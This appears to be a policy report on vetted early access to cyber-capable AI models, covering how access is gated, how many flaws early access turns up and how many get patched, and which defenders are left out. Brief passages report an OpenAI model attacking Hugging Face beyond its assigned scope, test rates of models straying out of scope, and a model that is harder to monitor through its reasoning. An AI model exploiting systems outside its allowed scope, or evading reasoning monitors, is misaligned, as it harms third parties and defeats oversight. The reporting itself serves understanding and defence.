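Blue and Red users must both pass an identity check and make legal declarations about their work. OpenAI also monitors them and restricts what they may use the models for. Since September 1, everyone with an individual Daybreak account has needed a hardware security key, a small device that proves the account holder is present. A criminal who tricks a defender into revealing a password can't log in without the key.

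Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that OpenAI also uses *IP allowlisting* for Red's high-risk tools, which lets an account work only from network addresses the customer has registered in advance. This makes a stolen login of little use outside the customer's network, but it doesn't stop a dishonest employee inside it.

The Vanguard USA reports further identity and account requirements for GPT-6 Cyber, and says the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behavior. These check-ins let OpenAI reconsider an approval during the work, when it can see what the customer is actually trying to do.

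An honest user's AI agent can also attack something it shouldn't, as OpenAI's own models did to Hugging Face in July. OpenAI therefore advises Daybreak customers to run agents in environments isolated from the open internet and from systems in daily use. As of August, it also strongly encouraged, but did not require, a setting in which a separate review checks an agent's riskier actions before they happen.

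OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to respect such limits. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that, in a test where the model could exploit services outside its assigned scope, it stayed within scope 99.93% of the time without special instructions, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI ran the test itself, and the model's training had included a simulation of the July incident, so the model could stray more often in unfamiliar settings.

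Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes Astra as better behaved overall than GPT-5.6 Sol but harder to monitor through its written reasoning under some adversarial conditions. A developer that supervises its agents partly by reading their reasoning may therefore need to rely more on monitoring their actions.

Critical infrastructure gets additional oversight. OpenAI works with Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems and that tested GPT-6 Cyber in a mock power plant. The model found two previously unknown flaws in software that engineers use to manage the settings of protective relays, which cut the power when something goes wrong. OpenAI adjusted the safeguards after the tests, according to ETV Bharat. Having a specialist test the model in a laboratory makes sense because a mistake on a real power grid could cause the harm the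 program is meant to prevent.

### Help for defenders who can't easily apply

An access tier for experts does little for a town's water department. In June, OpenAI began letting security vendors use GPT-5.5 with vetted access inside the products and services they sell. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) explains that approved organizations had until then mostly used these models on systems they owned or had permission to test. The 2025 framework recommends access through vendors for low-maturity organizations, since the vendor goes through the vetting and the customer buys a service.

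OpenAI expanded access in August by putting both Daybreak tiers on Amazon's cloud platform, so security teams can use them where their systems already run (OpenAI, *Daybreak models are now available on AWS*, 2026). In September, partners introduced more than 35 products and services built on the Daybreak models.

The largest effort is OpenAI's $1 billion program for defenders with small budgets. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to water and electricity operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. The program starts in the United States and also offers training and technical support. OpenAI wants recipients to use up the subsidy within six months, by early March 2027.

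Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) points out that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products. A utility can't spend it on replacing an old control system or on a night shift to watch for intruders. The credits help a utility that can't afford the model, but one with nobody to install patches may only get a longer list of flaws.

A pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) deals with that problem more directly. MS-ISAC provides warnings and emergency help to thousands of American public bodies, including schools and hospitals. The pilot gives an initial group of defenders Daybreak access and guided training in how to confirm findings, decide which matter most and organize repairs. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of that group.

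OpenAI also held a meeting of utility companies that together serve more than half of the US population. That figure reflects who attended, as Help Net Security notes, and doesn't show how many of the companies use the models.

This program began days after anyone could download GLM-5.3, too late to give small utilities a head start with capabilities at Mythos Preview's level. It can still shorten their exposure window, mainly by reducing the adoption lag, which is the time they need to start protecting their systems with a model.

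### How the other developers choose

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. In April, its Project Glasswing gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 to 50 organizations (counts vary), and it later expanded. Anthropic chose these partners and withheld the model from everyone else, so a company outside the group couldn't get access by proving its identity. Of the framework's three approaches, this is closest to denial by default, and it most resembles the scheme that gives access to a rapid-response group of keystone defenders.

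Anthropic has since added the Cyber Verification Program to vet users more generally, and it reportedly had three tiers by autumn 2026. Google also restricted the first release of Gemini 4 Argon. All three companies have first released a strong model only to selected users, but they differ in how quickly they expand access.

In May, Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense* contrasted Anthropic, which had restricted Mythos to a select few companies, with OpenAI, which was opening its security model to thousands of developers. By September, OpenAI's Daybreak had thousands of users in 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces. The contrast is weaker for the strongest models, because OpenAI also limited GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers at first, and Anthropic offered Claude Fable 5 to the public in June with safeguards.

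### Few users or many

A small group is easier to supervise. Suppose, for illustration, that each approved organization has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of letting an attacker use its access, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such leak in a year is about 5% with 50 organizations and about 86% with 2,000.

The actual difference in risk depends on who joins and what access they get. Small organizations probably have weaker security than Apple or Microsoft, which would make a large program riskier than the example suggests. But most members of a large program get only the lower tier, and a developer can close a hosted account once it notices abuse.

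A small early-access program can protect many people if it includes the right companies. Apple has more than two billion active devices, and an update can reach most of them without the owners knowing anything about AI. But Apple can't fix software that a hospital commissioned 15 years ago. Only an early-access program that has many members or works through vendors can reach software like that.

A developer can also use the two designs in sequence. The makers of widely used software could get a new model first and repair what they can, and a larger group could use it on its own systems a few weeks later. OpenAI plans something similar for GPT-6 Cyber, which is to reach all approved Red customers "over the coming weeks", according to Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

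### Identity or behavior as the test

An identity check is quick for honest users and gives the developer someone to hold responsible. But it is weak evidence about intentions, and a state agency can set up a real company to pass it. An employer's confirmation is stronger evidence, but requiring it excludes hobbyists and independent researchers, who find many flaws.

Monitoring users' behavior can catch an approved user who turns to crime or loses control of an account. It can also catch people the developer knows nothing about, as when Anthropic noticed the espionage group that was misusing Claude. But the group had already used the model by then. Routine penetration testing can also look much like a break-in. Monitoring also lets the developer see confidential work, which rules it out for some clients.

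The 2025 framework combines the two tests with a limit on what the access may be used for. A developer might approve a researcher to search one program for flaws and let the approval lapse when the work is finished, so a stolen account would be useful for less time. The drawback is that defenders' work changes quickly, and an incident responder can't know in advance which systems an intruder will reach.

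OpenAI has moved toward using both tests. The first version, in February, relied on an automated identity check for individuals. By November, users of the strongest model also faced network restrictions and extra checks while they worked.

### Who decides

In most of these schemes the developer judges the applicants, but it isn't neutral, because it earns money from those it approves and some applicants may compete with it. The 2025 framework suggests that an independent body could accredit security professionals instead. A researcher might then qualify once and use that accreditation with several developers, although each developer would have to trust the accreditor's standards.

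A government could know more than a company about whether an applicant works for a foreign intelligence service. It could also run the testing service itself, as a federal program in which an agency holds the model and defenders get the results. A water utility might find it easier to let a public agency probe its systems than to let a private company do so, though a foreign software maker might find it harder.

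So far, the US government has intervened more by deciding who may use the companies' models, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 in June. Its order to Anthropic barred foreign nationals, which is a crude way to separate attackers from defenders because people in many countries maintain the software that American hospitals and utilities run.

In its cybersecurity action plan from the spring, OpenAI argued for working through democratic institutions to make defensive tools available to trusted users across society. It thought advanced cyber capability was unlikely to remain concentrated in a few hands. Axios reported that by late June OpenAI had partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and institutions of the European Union. These partnerships may help defenders abroad, but companies in those countries aren't automatically approved for access.

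### How long approval takes

None of these programs appears to publish how long approval takes, although the wait delays defenders just as a restriction does. Before getting access, a defender has to apply, pass the checks, set up the required security and then wait for the developer to offer the model to their tier.

The automated check for individuals seeking basic vetted access may take only minutes. Access through OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* takes longer because it requires separate approval and setup. Small organizations that need a subsidy face more uncertainty, since OpenAI warns on the application form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, that applying guarantees neither access to a model nor "a particular timeline".

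The longest wait can come after approval. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6-Cyber on August 10 as part of Daybreak Red but, according to Channel NewsAsia, did not make it available to all Red customers until November 5. Some approved customers may therefore have waited up to 87 days, close to the 90-day delay in the earlier worked example. That same day, OpenAI gave the model's successor to a smaller group.

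Whether the wait for approval matters depends on which models attackers have in the meantime. If approval takes three weeks and attackers need five months to get a comparable model, the defender still has a head start of more than four months. But three weeks is far too long for a company that applies after discovering an intruder. Developers could reduce that risk by approving incident response firms in advance, so a hospital under attack can call one that already has access.

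## What early access has achieved in software security

Defenders with early access have found far more flaws than anyone has repaired. According to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (May 22, 2026), about 50 organizations used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within about six weeks. Anthropic didn't say how many of these the organizations had fixed, but it searched open-source software itself and published counts for each stage between a suspected flaw and a patch.

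### From a suspected flaw to a patch

By May 22, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The counts are its own.

| Stage | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by the model, any severity | 23,019 | |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 | 27% of suspected flaws |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 28% of those rated high or critical |
| Valid | 1,587 | 91% of those checked |
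| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | 62% of those checked |
| High or critical, reported to maintainers | 530 | different basis |
| Patched | 75 | 14% of those reported |

Nobody had yet checked most of the 6,202 suspected flaws. Six outside security firms did nearly all the checking. They tried to reproduce each flaw, judged its severity and, if it was real, wrote a report for the maintainers. About nine in ten of the checked flaws were real, but nearly a third of the real ones were less serious than the model had rated them.

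The 530 reported flaws include 175 that Anthropic sent unchecked at the maintainers' request, with only the model's estimate of severity, so not all of the 530 are among the 1,094 confirmed flaws. The other 355 or so had been checked. Anthropic had confirmed another 827 serious flaws but hadn't yet reported them, so even maintainers with time to spare couldn't have started fixing those.

Anthropic also projected that the 6,202 findings would yield nearly 3,900 confirmed serious flaws. It assumed that the unchecked findings would be confirmed at the same rate as the checked ones, which may be optimistic if the firms checked the most promising findings first.

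The count of 75 patches looks worse than it was, partly because Anthropic's reports were still early in the 90 days that developers usually get to fix a flaw before its finder publishes the details. The count may also be too low, because maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it. Anthropic uses Claude to look for these fixes but expects to miss some. However, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to write patches, and the time left in the 90-day period doesn't solve that problem.

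In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it wouldn't document. Anthropic withheld the details because attackers could use them against unpatched software.

Anthropic also reported that a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch. It didn't explain the calculation, but the average presumably leaves out the 455 flaws that were still open, since they had no repair time yet. Maintainers tend to finish the easy repairs first, so the real average is longer than two weeks, possibly by months.

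### The count in November

Anthropic's later figures allow a fairer test because the first reports are now more than five months old. Its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), last updated on November 2, includes flaws of every severity, so its totals for May are larger than those above.

| Every severity | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
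| Judged valid | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6% to 12%. Even 12% understates how often maintainers eventually fix a flaw, because many of the reports in the November total were new. The 1,596 reports that maintainers had received by May 22 are a better guide, because the 90-day period for the last of them ended in August. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws from this group, about three-fifths of those flaws would have had no recorded patch by November. That is hard to reconcile with a typical repair time of two weeks.

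This doesn't mean that three-fifths of the group are dangerous flaws that remain open. Most of the early reports went out unchecked, and some were surely mistaken. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that even "valid" findings include duplicates and bugs that maintainers decided not to fix. In November Anthropic discovered that many reported findings duplicated its other findings and stopped counting the duplicates, which lowered some totals.

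Maintainers also seem to be falling behind on their mail. They had acknowledged 91% of the reports in May and 71% in November.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, has checked these totals against Anthropic's ledger, a public list of each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he points out that in late summer the dashboard gave 421 patched flaws and the ledger only 202. By November the dashboard had 629 and the ledger 217, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic hadn't answered the magazine's questions by publication. One possible explanation is that the ledger reveals a finding only after its disclosure period ends, so recent patches may not appear there as fixes yet.

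Garrity also found that Claude rates flaws as more serious than maintainers do. Among findings rated by both, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for maintainers. The May count of 6,202 serious flaws was based on Claude's ratings, so it is probably much too high.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, had worse results than the averages suggest. By November 6, he had analyzed 34 of the 45 reports he received through Glasswing. Of those, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low severity. A heavily examined program like cURL may have few serious flaws left to find, but each mistaken report still takes up its maintainer's time. If Anthropic sends thousands of unchecked reports to save its own reviewers time, the maintainers have to do the checking.

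OpenAI has tried to relieve maintainers by supplying patches along with reports. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) introduces a program in which engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits spend a week on a project, checking what the models find and writing fixes. By early November, Trail of Bits had reported 2,055 issues in 72 codebases and written patches for 679. Maintainers had accepted 472 of those patches, which fixed 23% of all the issues. That is about twice Anthropic's share, though the two aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's program works with maintainers who applied for help and its "issues" may include lesser bugs. Maintainers had accepted 70% of the patches, but two-thirds of the issues had no patch yet, so repair was slower than discovery even with paid engineers and OpenAI's best models.

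### Companies that repair their own software

Anthropic's partners could often move faster than volunteers because they were fixing their own code. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) adds that Mozilla ran this search before releasing Firefox 150, so users could get the fixes in an ordinary browser update.

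Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its team told Anthropic that the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Cloudflare runs these systems itself, so it can fix them without waiting for customers to install updates, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of the bugs Cloudflare has fixed.

Other large companies also appear to be fixing their software faster. A Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle began publishing its main security updates monthly instead of quarterly. One partner bank also used Mythos Preview to detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

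OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber later found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, by the company's count, and Mozilla rated them all high-severity. The model also showed that 30 known Firefox issues were more serious than anyone had reported, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber to find and fix security flaws*. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* reports that Mozilla has patched all 81, while Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) says only that Mozilla has released fixes for many of them. The narrower claim is safer, and it fits senior Firefox engineer Brian Grinstead's statement that the model had helped Mozilla "ship fixes to millions of users."

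In OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel, its agents wrote a patch for each of the 948 flaws they had exploited, but the kernel's maintainers had accepted only 61 by the end of the project. By early November, OpenAI had sent the maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches and was still working on others. Press accounts confuse writing a patch with getting it accepted. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, for example, uses "patched" for flaws that the agents had written patches for, whether or not the maintainers had accepted them.

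Finding and exploiting such flaws has also become cheaper. ENTER.CO's *OpenAI* reports that in July the same system, running GPT-5.6 Sol, produced 166 exploits for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. The October search cost less than half as much per exploit. Costs would presumably fall similarly for a criminal group with a comparable model.

International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* notes that OpenAI's results have had little independent verification. The patches are easier to verify than the benchmark scores, because the kernel's code is public and anyone can see which fixes its maintainers have accepted.

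### Between a patch and protection

Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, and it warns that users may not have installed it. Firefox normally updates itself, but an administrator often has to update a company's servers and has good reasons to wait. For example, Microsoft's April security update could send the Windows servers that manage employee logins into a restart loop, and Microsoft didn't issue a repair until April 19. A hospital that installed the April update immediately might have locked out its own staff.

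Administrators also have far more patches to test than before. Microsoft fixed an average of about 100 flaws a month last year. Hackaday's weekly column *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that it fixed more than 1,400 in October alone. By mid-November the column put the total for the year above 5,100. Canonical, which publishes Ubuntu, now lets paying customers install AI-written security patches before its engineers have finished testing them. This saves time, but customers must find out for themselves whether a patch breaks something.

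Some repairs are laborious even when a patch exists. On November 17 the security research firm Calif announced a flaw in OpenJDK, the software that runs many Java programs, and the developers released fixes that afternoon. According to Hackaday, administrators must replace every copy of the Java runtime, including those inside packaged applications. The usual tools for finding outdated software libraries won't find it. Calif had planned to keep the flaw private longer but said the details had leaked. The same thing had happened in October with a flaw in the web programming language PHP, whose developers had to rush out a fix.

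Meanwhile, the patch points attackers to the flaw, as it did in the React case, and AI models have made it much easier to write the exploit. Anthropic tested this with flaws that Mozilla had already patched in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

*Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Mozilla has seen signs that GLM-5.3, a model attackers can download, can turn a Firefox patch into an exploit for older versions. Google has also found at least one attack operation in which an AI agent turns newly released patches into exploits without human help, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). Users therefore need to install each patch that early access produces before such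 agents can exploit the flaw it fixes, and someone who updates a month late may be worse off than if nobody had found the flaw.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA now gives federal agencies very short deadlines for patching software. On November 9 it added a flaw in some installations of OpenSSH, a common remote-login program, to its list of flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting, and gave agencies three days to install the patch. A town's water department doesn't have to meet that deadline and may not have anyone able to install the patch that quickly.

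### Whether attackers would have found the same flaws

An early patch protects people from attackers who would have found the flaw on their own. If no attacker would have found it, the patch adds little protection and draws attention to the flaw while some users still run the old version. The value of early access therefore depends on how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws, a rate researchers call *rediscovery*.

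Two studies from 2017 found that the chance of someone else discovering the same software flaw within a year is fairly low. RAND estimated that other people find and disclose about 5.7% of a private stockpile of zero-days within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, put the yearly rate at 15% to 20% for flaws in widely used software such as browsers. RAND studied secret exploits while *Taking Stock* studied reported flaws, which may explain part of the difference.

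The rate may be much higher now that many people search with similar models. The OpenSSH developers say that an AI tool has several times found a security bug that a different researcher then found independently, so they now release fixes more often instead of saving them up. Garrity counted 18 Glasswing findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, or about 9% if he was counting among the roughly 200 findings the ledger listed as fixed. VulnCheck describes a similar case in which the security company Aisle found and fixed an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it.

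OpenAI's Linux search suggests an even higher figure. OpenAI counted 588 of the 948 exploitable flaws as previously unknown, which leaves 360. Help Net Security reports that by the end of the project, maintainers had patched 61 of the flaws and people were publicly reporting and discussing 299, which also adds up to 360. If the match isn't a coincidence, other people had already found 38% of the flaws, and some or all of the 61 patches may have been unrelated to OpenAI's work.

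The 38% isn't a yearly rate, and many people were searching the Linux kernel at the time, so it can't be compared with the 2017 figures to calculate an increase. It also doesn't directly measure what criminals find, because they don't announce it, but they can use some of the same tools. TechSpot (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 recently helped uncover more than 1,000 critical flaws in major open-source projects, including the kernel. Anyone who downloaded the model could attempt a similar search and keep the results private.

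If rediscovery is becoming common, early access is more useful, but slow repairs are also more dangerous. A flaw on Anthropic's waiting list posed relatively little risk when only Anthropic could find it, but the risk grows with each new model that can find it too.

However, one model can miss many flaws that another finds. Mozilla had already searched Firefox with several generations of leading models before GPT-6 Cyber found the 81 new serious flaws. Defenders who fix everything one model can find may have to start again when attackers get the next one, so they would need a new head start with each important model.

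### The adoption lag and the head start

Defenders of open-source software had a head start of a little under five months at the level of Mythos Preview, from its announcement in April until anyone could download GLM-5.3. The adoption lag was longer than that for most of the flaws Anthropic reported. The total of 421 patches that Garrity saw on the dashboard apparently dates from August 26, days before the GLM-5.3 weights appeared. Even if all of those patches were for the 1,596 findings reported by May 22, maintainers would have fixed only about a quarter of those findings in time. The real record is somewhat better, because some flaws were fixed quietly and some reports were mistaken. But the count also covers only the release of patches, and nobody appears to have measured how long users took to install them.

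Mozilla had plenty of time, whereas the same head start was too short for many volunteer projects. It had fixed its 271 flaws by early May, nearly four months before the release of GLM-5.3, and Firefox could then distribute most of the repairs automatically.

A longer restriction would have helped the volunteers only if somebody had used the extra time to check reports and write patches. From May to November, Anthropic's count of reported flaws grew by about 150 a week and its count of patched flaws by about 23. A few more months at that pace would have lengthened the list of open reports. Extra engineers for maintainers could do more, as Patch the Planet is trying to show. So could automatic updates, and neither measure depends on keeping a model from attackers.

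Fixes may be catching up with reports in at least one important project, the Linux kernel. In November, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still oversees the kernel, passed on a claim that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, adding that this "sounds lovely if true." Companies pay many of the kernel's developers, so a small project with one unpaid maintainer may take much longer to catch up.

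### Whether attacks have fallen

Attacks on software flaws seem to have increased in 2026. Google's threat researchers counted 5,045 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in January and 10,740 in August, and ITPro reports that they warned the number of exploited vulnerabilities rose similarly. Early access hasn't stopped skilled attackers from finding flaws first. A suspected Chinese espionage group used an unknown flaw in VMware vCenter, which manages companies' virtual servers, from at least early September, more than two months before Broadcom released a fix.

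The number of disclosed flaws is a poor measure of danger, partly because it rises when defenders search harder. It also includes weak reports, which Epoch AI tries to keep out of its own count of severe flaws by including only those reported by 21 established organizations. Attackers use only a tiny share of the flaws that become public. Of about 95,000 flaws that received an official identifier this year, CISA lists around 200 as exploited.

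Attackers are exploiting almost none of the flaws found through Glasswing, but this supports neither Garrity, who cites it as a criticism, nor supporters, who might take it as proof that the patches arrived in time. Anthropic's findings had produced only 230 official vulnerability records by November. At the ratio of one in 475, fewer than one of those would be expected on CISA's list even if early access had made no difference.

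The overall rise in attacks also does not show that early access failed, because attackers had better models and more publicly known flaws to use in August than in January. Without early access, the rise might have been larger. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar software that got help at different times. Anthropic has far more suspected flaws than its reviewers can check, so it already has to prioritize some projects. It could randomly order projects with similar numbers of users, and researchers could then compare how often attackers exploited flaws in the early and late groups over the same months.

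A study of how early access affects attacks would have to count attacks that came before a patch separately from those that came after. Early access should reduce the first kind, but it could increase the second because defenders would publish more patches for attackers to study. Since exploitation is rare, the study would need data from thousands of projects or several years.

Anthropic could use its ledger to answer part of the question sooner. The ledger contains a hash for each finding, a short code computed from the flaw's details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can confirm that they match and that Anthropic had the finding by the time the hash appeared. When a new zero-day turns up in an attack, Anthropic could publish the matching entry, if there is one. The share of zero-days with a match would show how many attacks a faster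 repair might have prevented. If hardly any matched, attackers and defenders would still be finding mostly different flaws.

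## Defenders outside the schemes, and leaks from within them

Most organizations will never use a restricted model, and many don't need to. A supplier with access can find and fix a flaw in its product, and the update then protects every customer who installs it. Those customers' exposure depends on how early the supplier gets access, how long the repair takes and how soon they install the update, not on when they could use the model themselves.

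### How a supplier's access protects its customers

PHP, a programming language behind up to 70% of websites, was repaired this way in October 2026. A researcher using GPT-5.6 Sol found a critical flaw in PHP, and the security company Wiz independently found the same flaw and a second one, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*. OpenAI's Patch the Planet program helped coordinate the response for two months. PHP's maintainers led the work on the fixes, while Wiz, Cloudflare and others helped with testing and prepared protections in advance. The maintainers released the fixes on October 21, and a school with a PHP website could install them without knowing that anyone had used an AI model.

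The school had to hurry, though. ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* reports that, according to Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, the company saw thousands of attempted attacks in the hours before the public announcement and hundreds of thousands within two hours after it.

The Java repairs in November also began with access to a restricted model. Calif used GPT-6 Cyber to find several flaws in the language, which 90% of Fortune 500 companies use. Business Standard's *Oracle's Java software faces major cyber threat, US agency issues warning* reports that Calif had told Oracle about the flaws the month before. Calif also worked with Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and government agencies from five English-speaking countries. Airlines, banks and hospitals that run Java got the fixes without applying to OpenAI for access to the model.

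### Where the updates don't reach

Suppliers eventually stop fixing old versions of their software. The US cybersecurity agency CISA told organizations still running PHP 8.1 or earlier to take those systems offline until they could update them. ITPro quotes an engineer at the security company ArmorCode who expects that many organizations run such versions and would also have to upgrade the applications built on them. A town that can't afford this must either shut down its website or leave it exposed. Early access may have made such a town less safe, because it led to the publication of a flaw the town can't fix.

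Other organizations run PHP without knowing it, because it came inside a product they bought. They have to ask each supplier and contractor whether its product contains PHP and whether the fix is in place.

Custom software has no outside supplier to search it for vulnerabilities. Developments Today's *Defensive AI is advancing, but access is uneven*, which summarizes reporting by the news site Rest of World, says that some governments commission their own systems partly to avoid depending on American companies. It adds that those systems may fall behind while widely used commercial software gets fixed quickly. A government that chose independence for security reasons could therefore miss most of the benefit of early access.

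Volunteer-run projects have users waiting for updates, but often nobody has time to write them. OpenAI says Trail of Bits committed its entire security research organization to the start of Patch the Planet, yet the program had reached only 72 codebases by early November.

The last obstacle is customers' own security practices. A 2025 UK government survey, cited in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, found that 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given any staff cybersecurity training in the past year. The 32% probably understates how many businesses install updates promptly, since some without such a policy may have computers that update automatically. But even a two-week delay would have been far too long to protect a business from the first attacks on PHP.

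*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls businesses like these "trailing-edge organizations" and argues that their neglect of security was partly rational. Most attacks used to need skilled people at many stages, and vulnerable companies far outnumbered attackers. A company with little worth stealing could reasonably expect attackers to leave it alone. Companies tended to spend more on security only after an attack.

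AI makes this a worse bet because it reduces the cost of each attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that breaking into a small manufacturer takes $20,000 of skilled labor and brings in $5,000 on average. No criminal who wants money would attack it. If a model cuts the cost to $1,000, the same company becomes a profitable target, even though its defenses and data haven't changed.

These organizations complicate the symmetry objection. A manufacturer with no security staff wouldn't use a restricted model even if it had one, so withholding the model doesn't harm it directly. It still benefits from every month in which attacks remain expensive. It is harmed only indirectly, when a restriction also delays the suppliers who write its updates. Giving those suppliers early access avoids most of that harm while still withholding the model from attackers.

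### Running costs and mistakes

Some defenders who are approved to use a strong model still can't afford to use it widely. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, points out that automated security tools used to need relatively little computing power. The most capable AI models need much more, especially when they work on a problem for a long time. If this continues, defenders may not be able to afford to run the best models on everything they have to protect, while attackers can pay to search one promising part of it.

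If a hospital had 400 systems and each cost $3,000 to search thoroughly, it would have to spend $1.2 million to cover them all. An attacker could start with $3,000 and might need several tries, but 20 tries would still cost only $60,000. The hospital would also have to pay again when it changed its software or when a better model appeared.

Costs favor defenders more when software has many users. OpenAI's October search of the Linux kernel also cost about $1.2 million, but everyone who runs Linux can use the resulting patches, so the cost per user is tiny. The problem CNAS describes is therefore most serious for custom systems, whose owners cannot split the cost with anyone. Prices have fallen since CNAS published its analysis in September 2025, but cheaper searches also help the hospital's attacker, and the hospital still has many more systems to search.

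Mistakes also harm defenders more than attackers. An attacker's AI agent can fail nine times and still break in on the tenth try, while a defender's agent that makes one bad change to a hospital network can lock nurses out of patient records. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) cites a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted airports around the world. CNAS adds that attackers who don't mind collateral damage have the least to lose from unreliable tools.

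The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes the same difference in terms of timing: defenders, unlike attackers, have to wait for tools they can rely on. Part of the adoption lag is therefore time spent testing. If both sides get a model on the same day, attackers can use it immediately, while a careful hospital may spend months testing whether it is safe to run.

### Countries and central banks outside the first group

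Most of the roughly 40 organizations that first received Claude Mythos Preview were American, including Amazon, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Developments Today reports that most governments and central banks had no access. *Bracing for Mythos* (Aryan and Shinde, 2026) reports that Nasscom, India's technology industry association, called it "imperative" that Anthropic include Indian firms.

Financial regulators were worried that central banks had been left out, because banks in different countries depend on each other's systems. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, asked Anthropic to brief the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and market regulators from the G20 countries. The Irish Times' *Anthropic to brief global financial watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had agreed. Anthropic had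 also agreed to a White House request not to distribute the model more widely. A briefing can help a central bank decide which risks to deal with first, but the bank still can't use the model to search its own software for flaws.

Officials at the International Monetary Fund warned that developing countries might suffer most, because they often have fewer resources and attackers may look for regions with weak defenses.

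Banks without access to Mythos could still do something to protect themselves. Larger banks passed on what they had found to smaller ones, according to the World Economic Forum's *Banks race to patch cyber vulnerabilities and other cybersecurity news* (2026). Frank Elderson, of the European Central Bank's executive board, told banks that lack of access was "no excuse for doing nothing". Banks can indeed do much of their preparation without a restricted model, but none of this finds an unknown flaw in a program that only one bank uses.

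European institutions were among the first to be offered access to the models rather than just briefings. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) notes that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos after talks, and that OpenAI decided to give the European Commission access to its cyber model. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries would join the project. Many supply widely used software, and others provide power, water, healthcare or communications.

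Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The Financial Times obtained a partial list of countries, which Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces from TechCrunch. The list includes India, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and eight European countries, but none in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia.

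Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing 200 organizations by how many people an attack could affect is sensible, but it favors large suppliers and large countries. A central bank that serves two million people can rank far down the list even if it is as essential to them as a larger bank is to its own country. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber capabilities, and 200 is at most 0.1% of that number.

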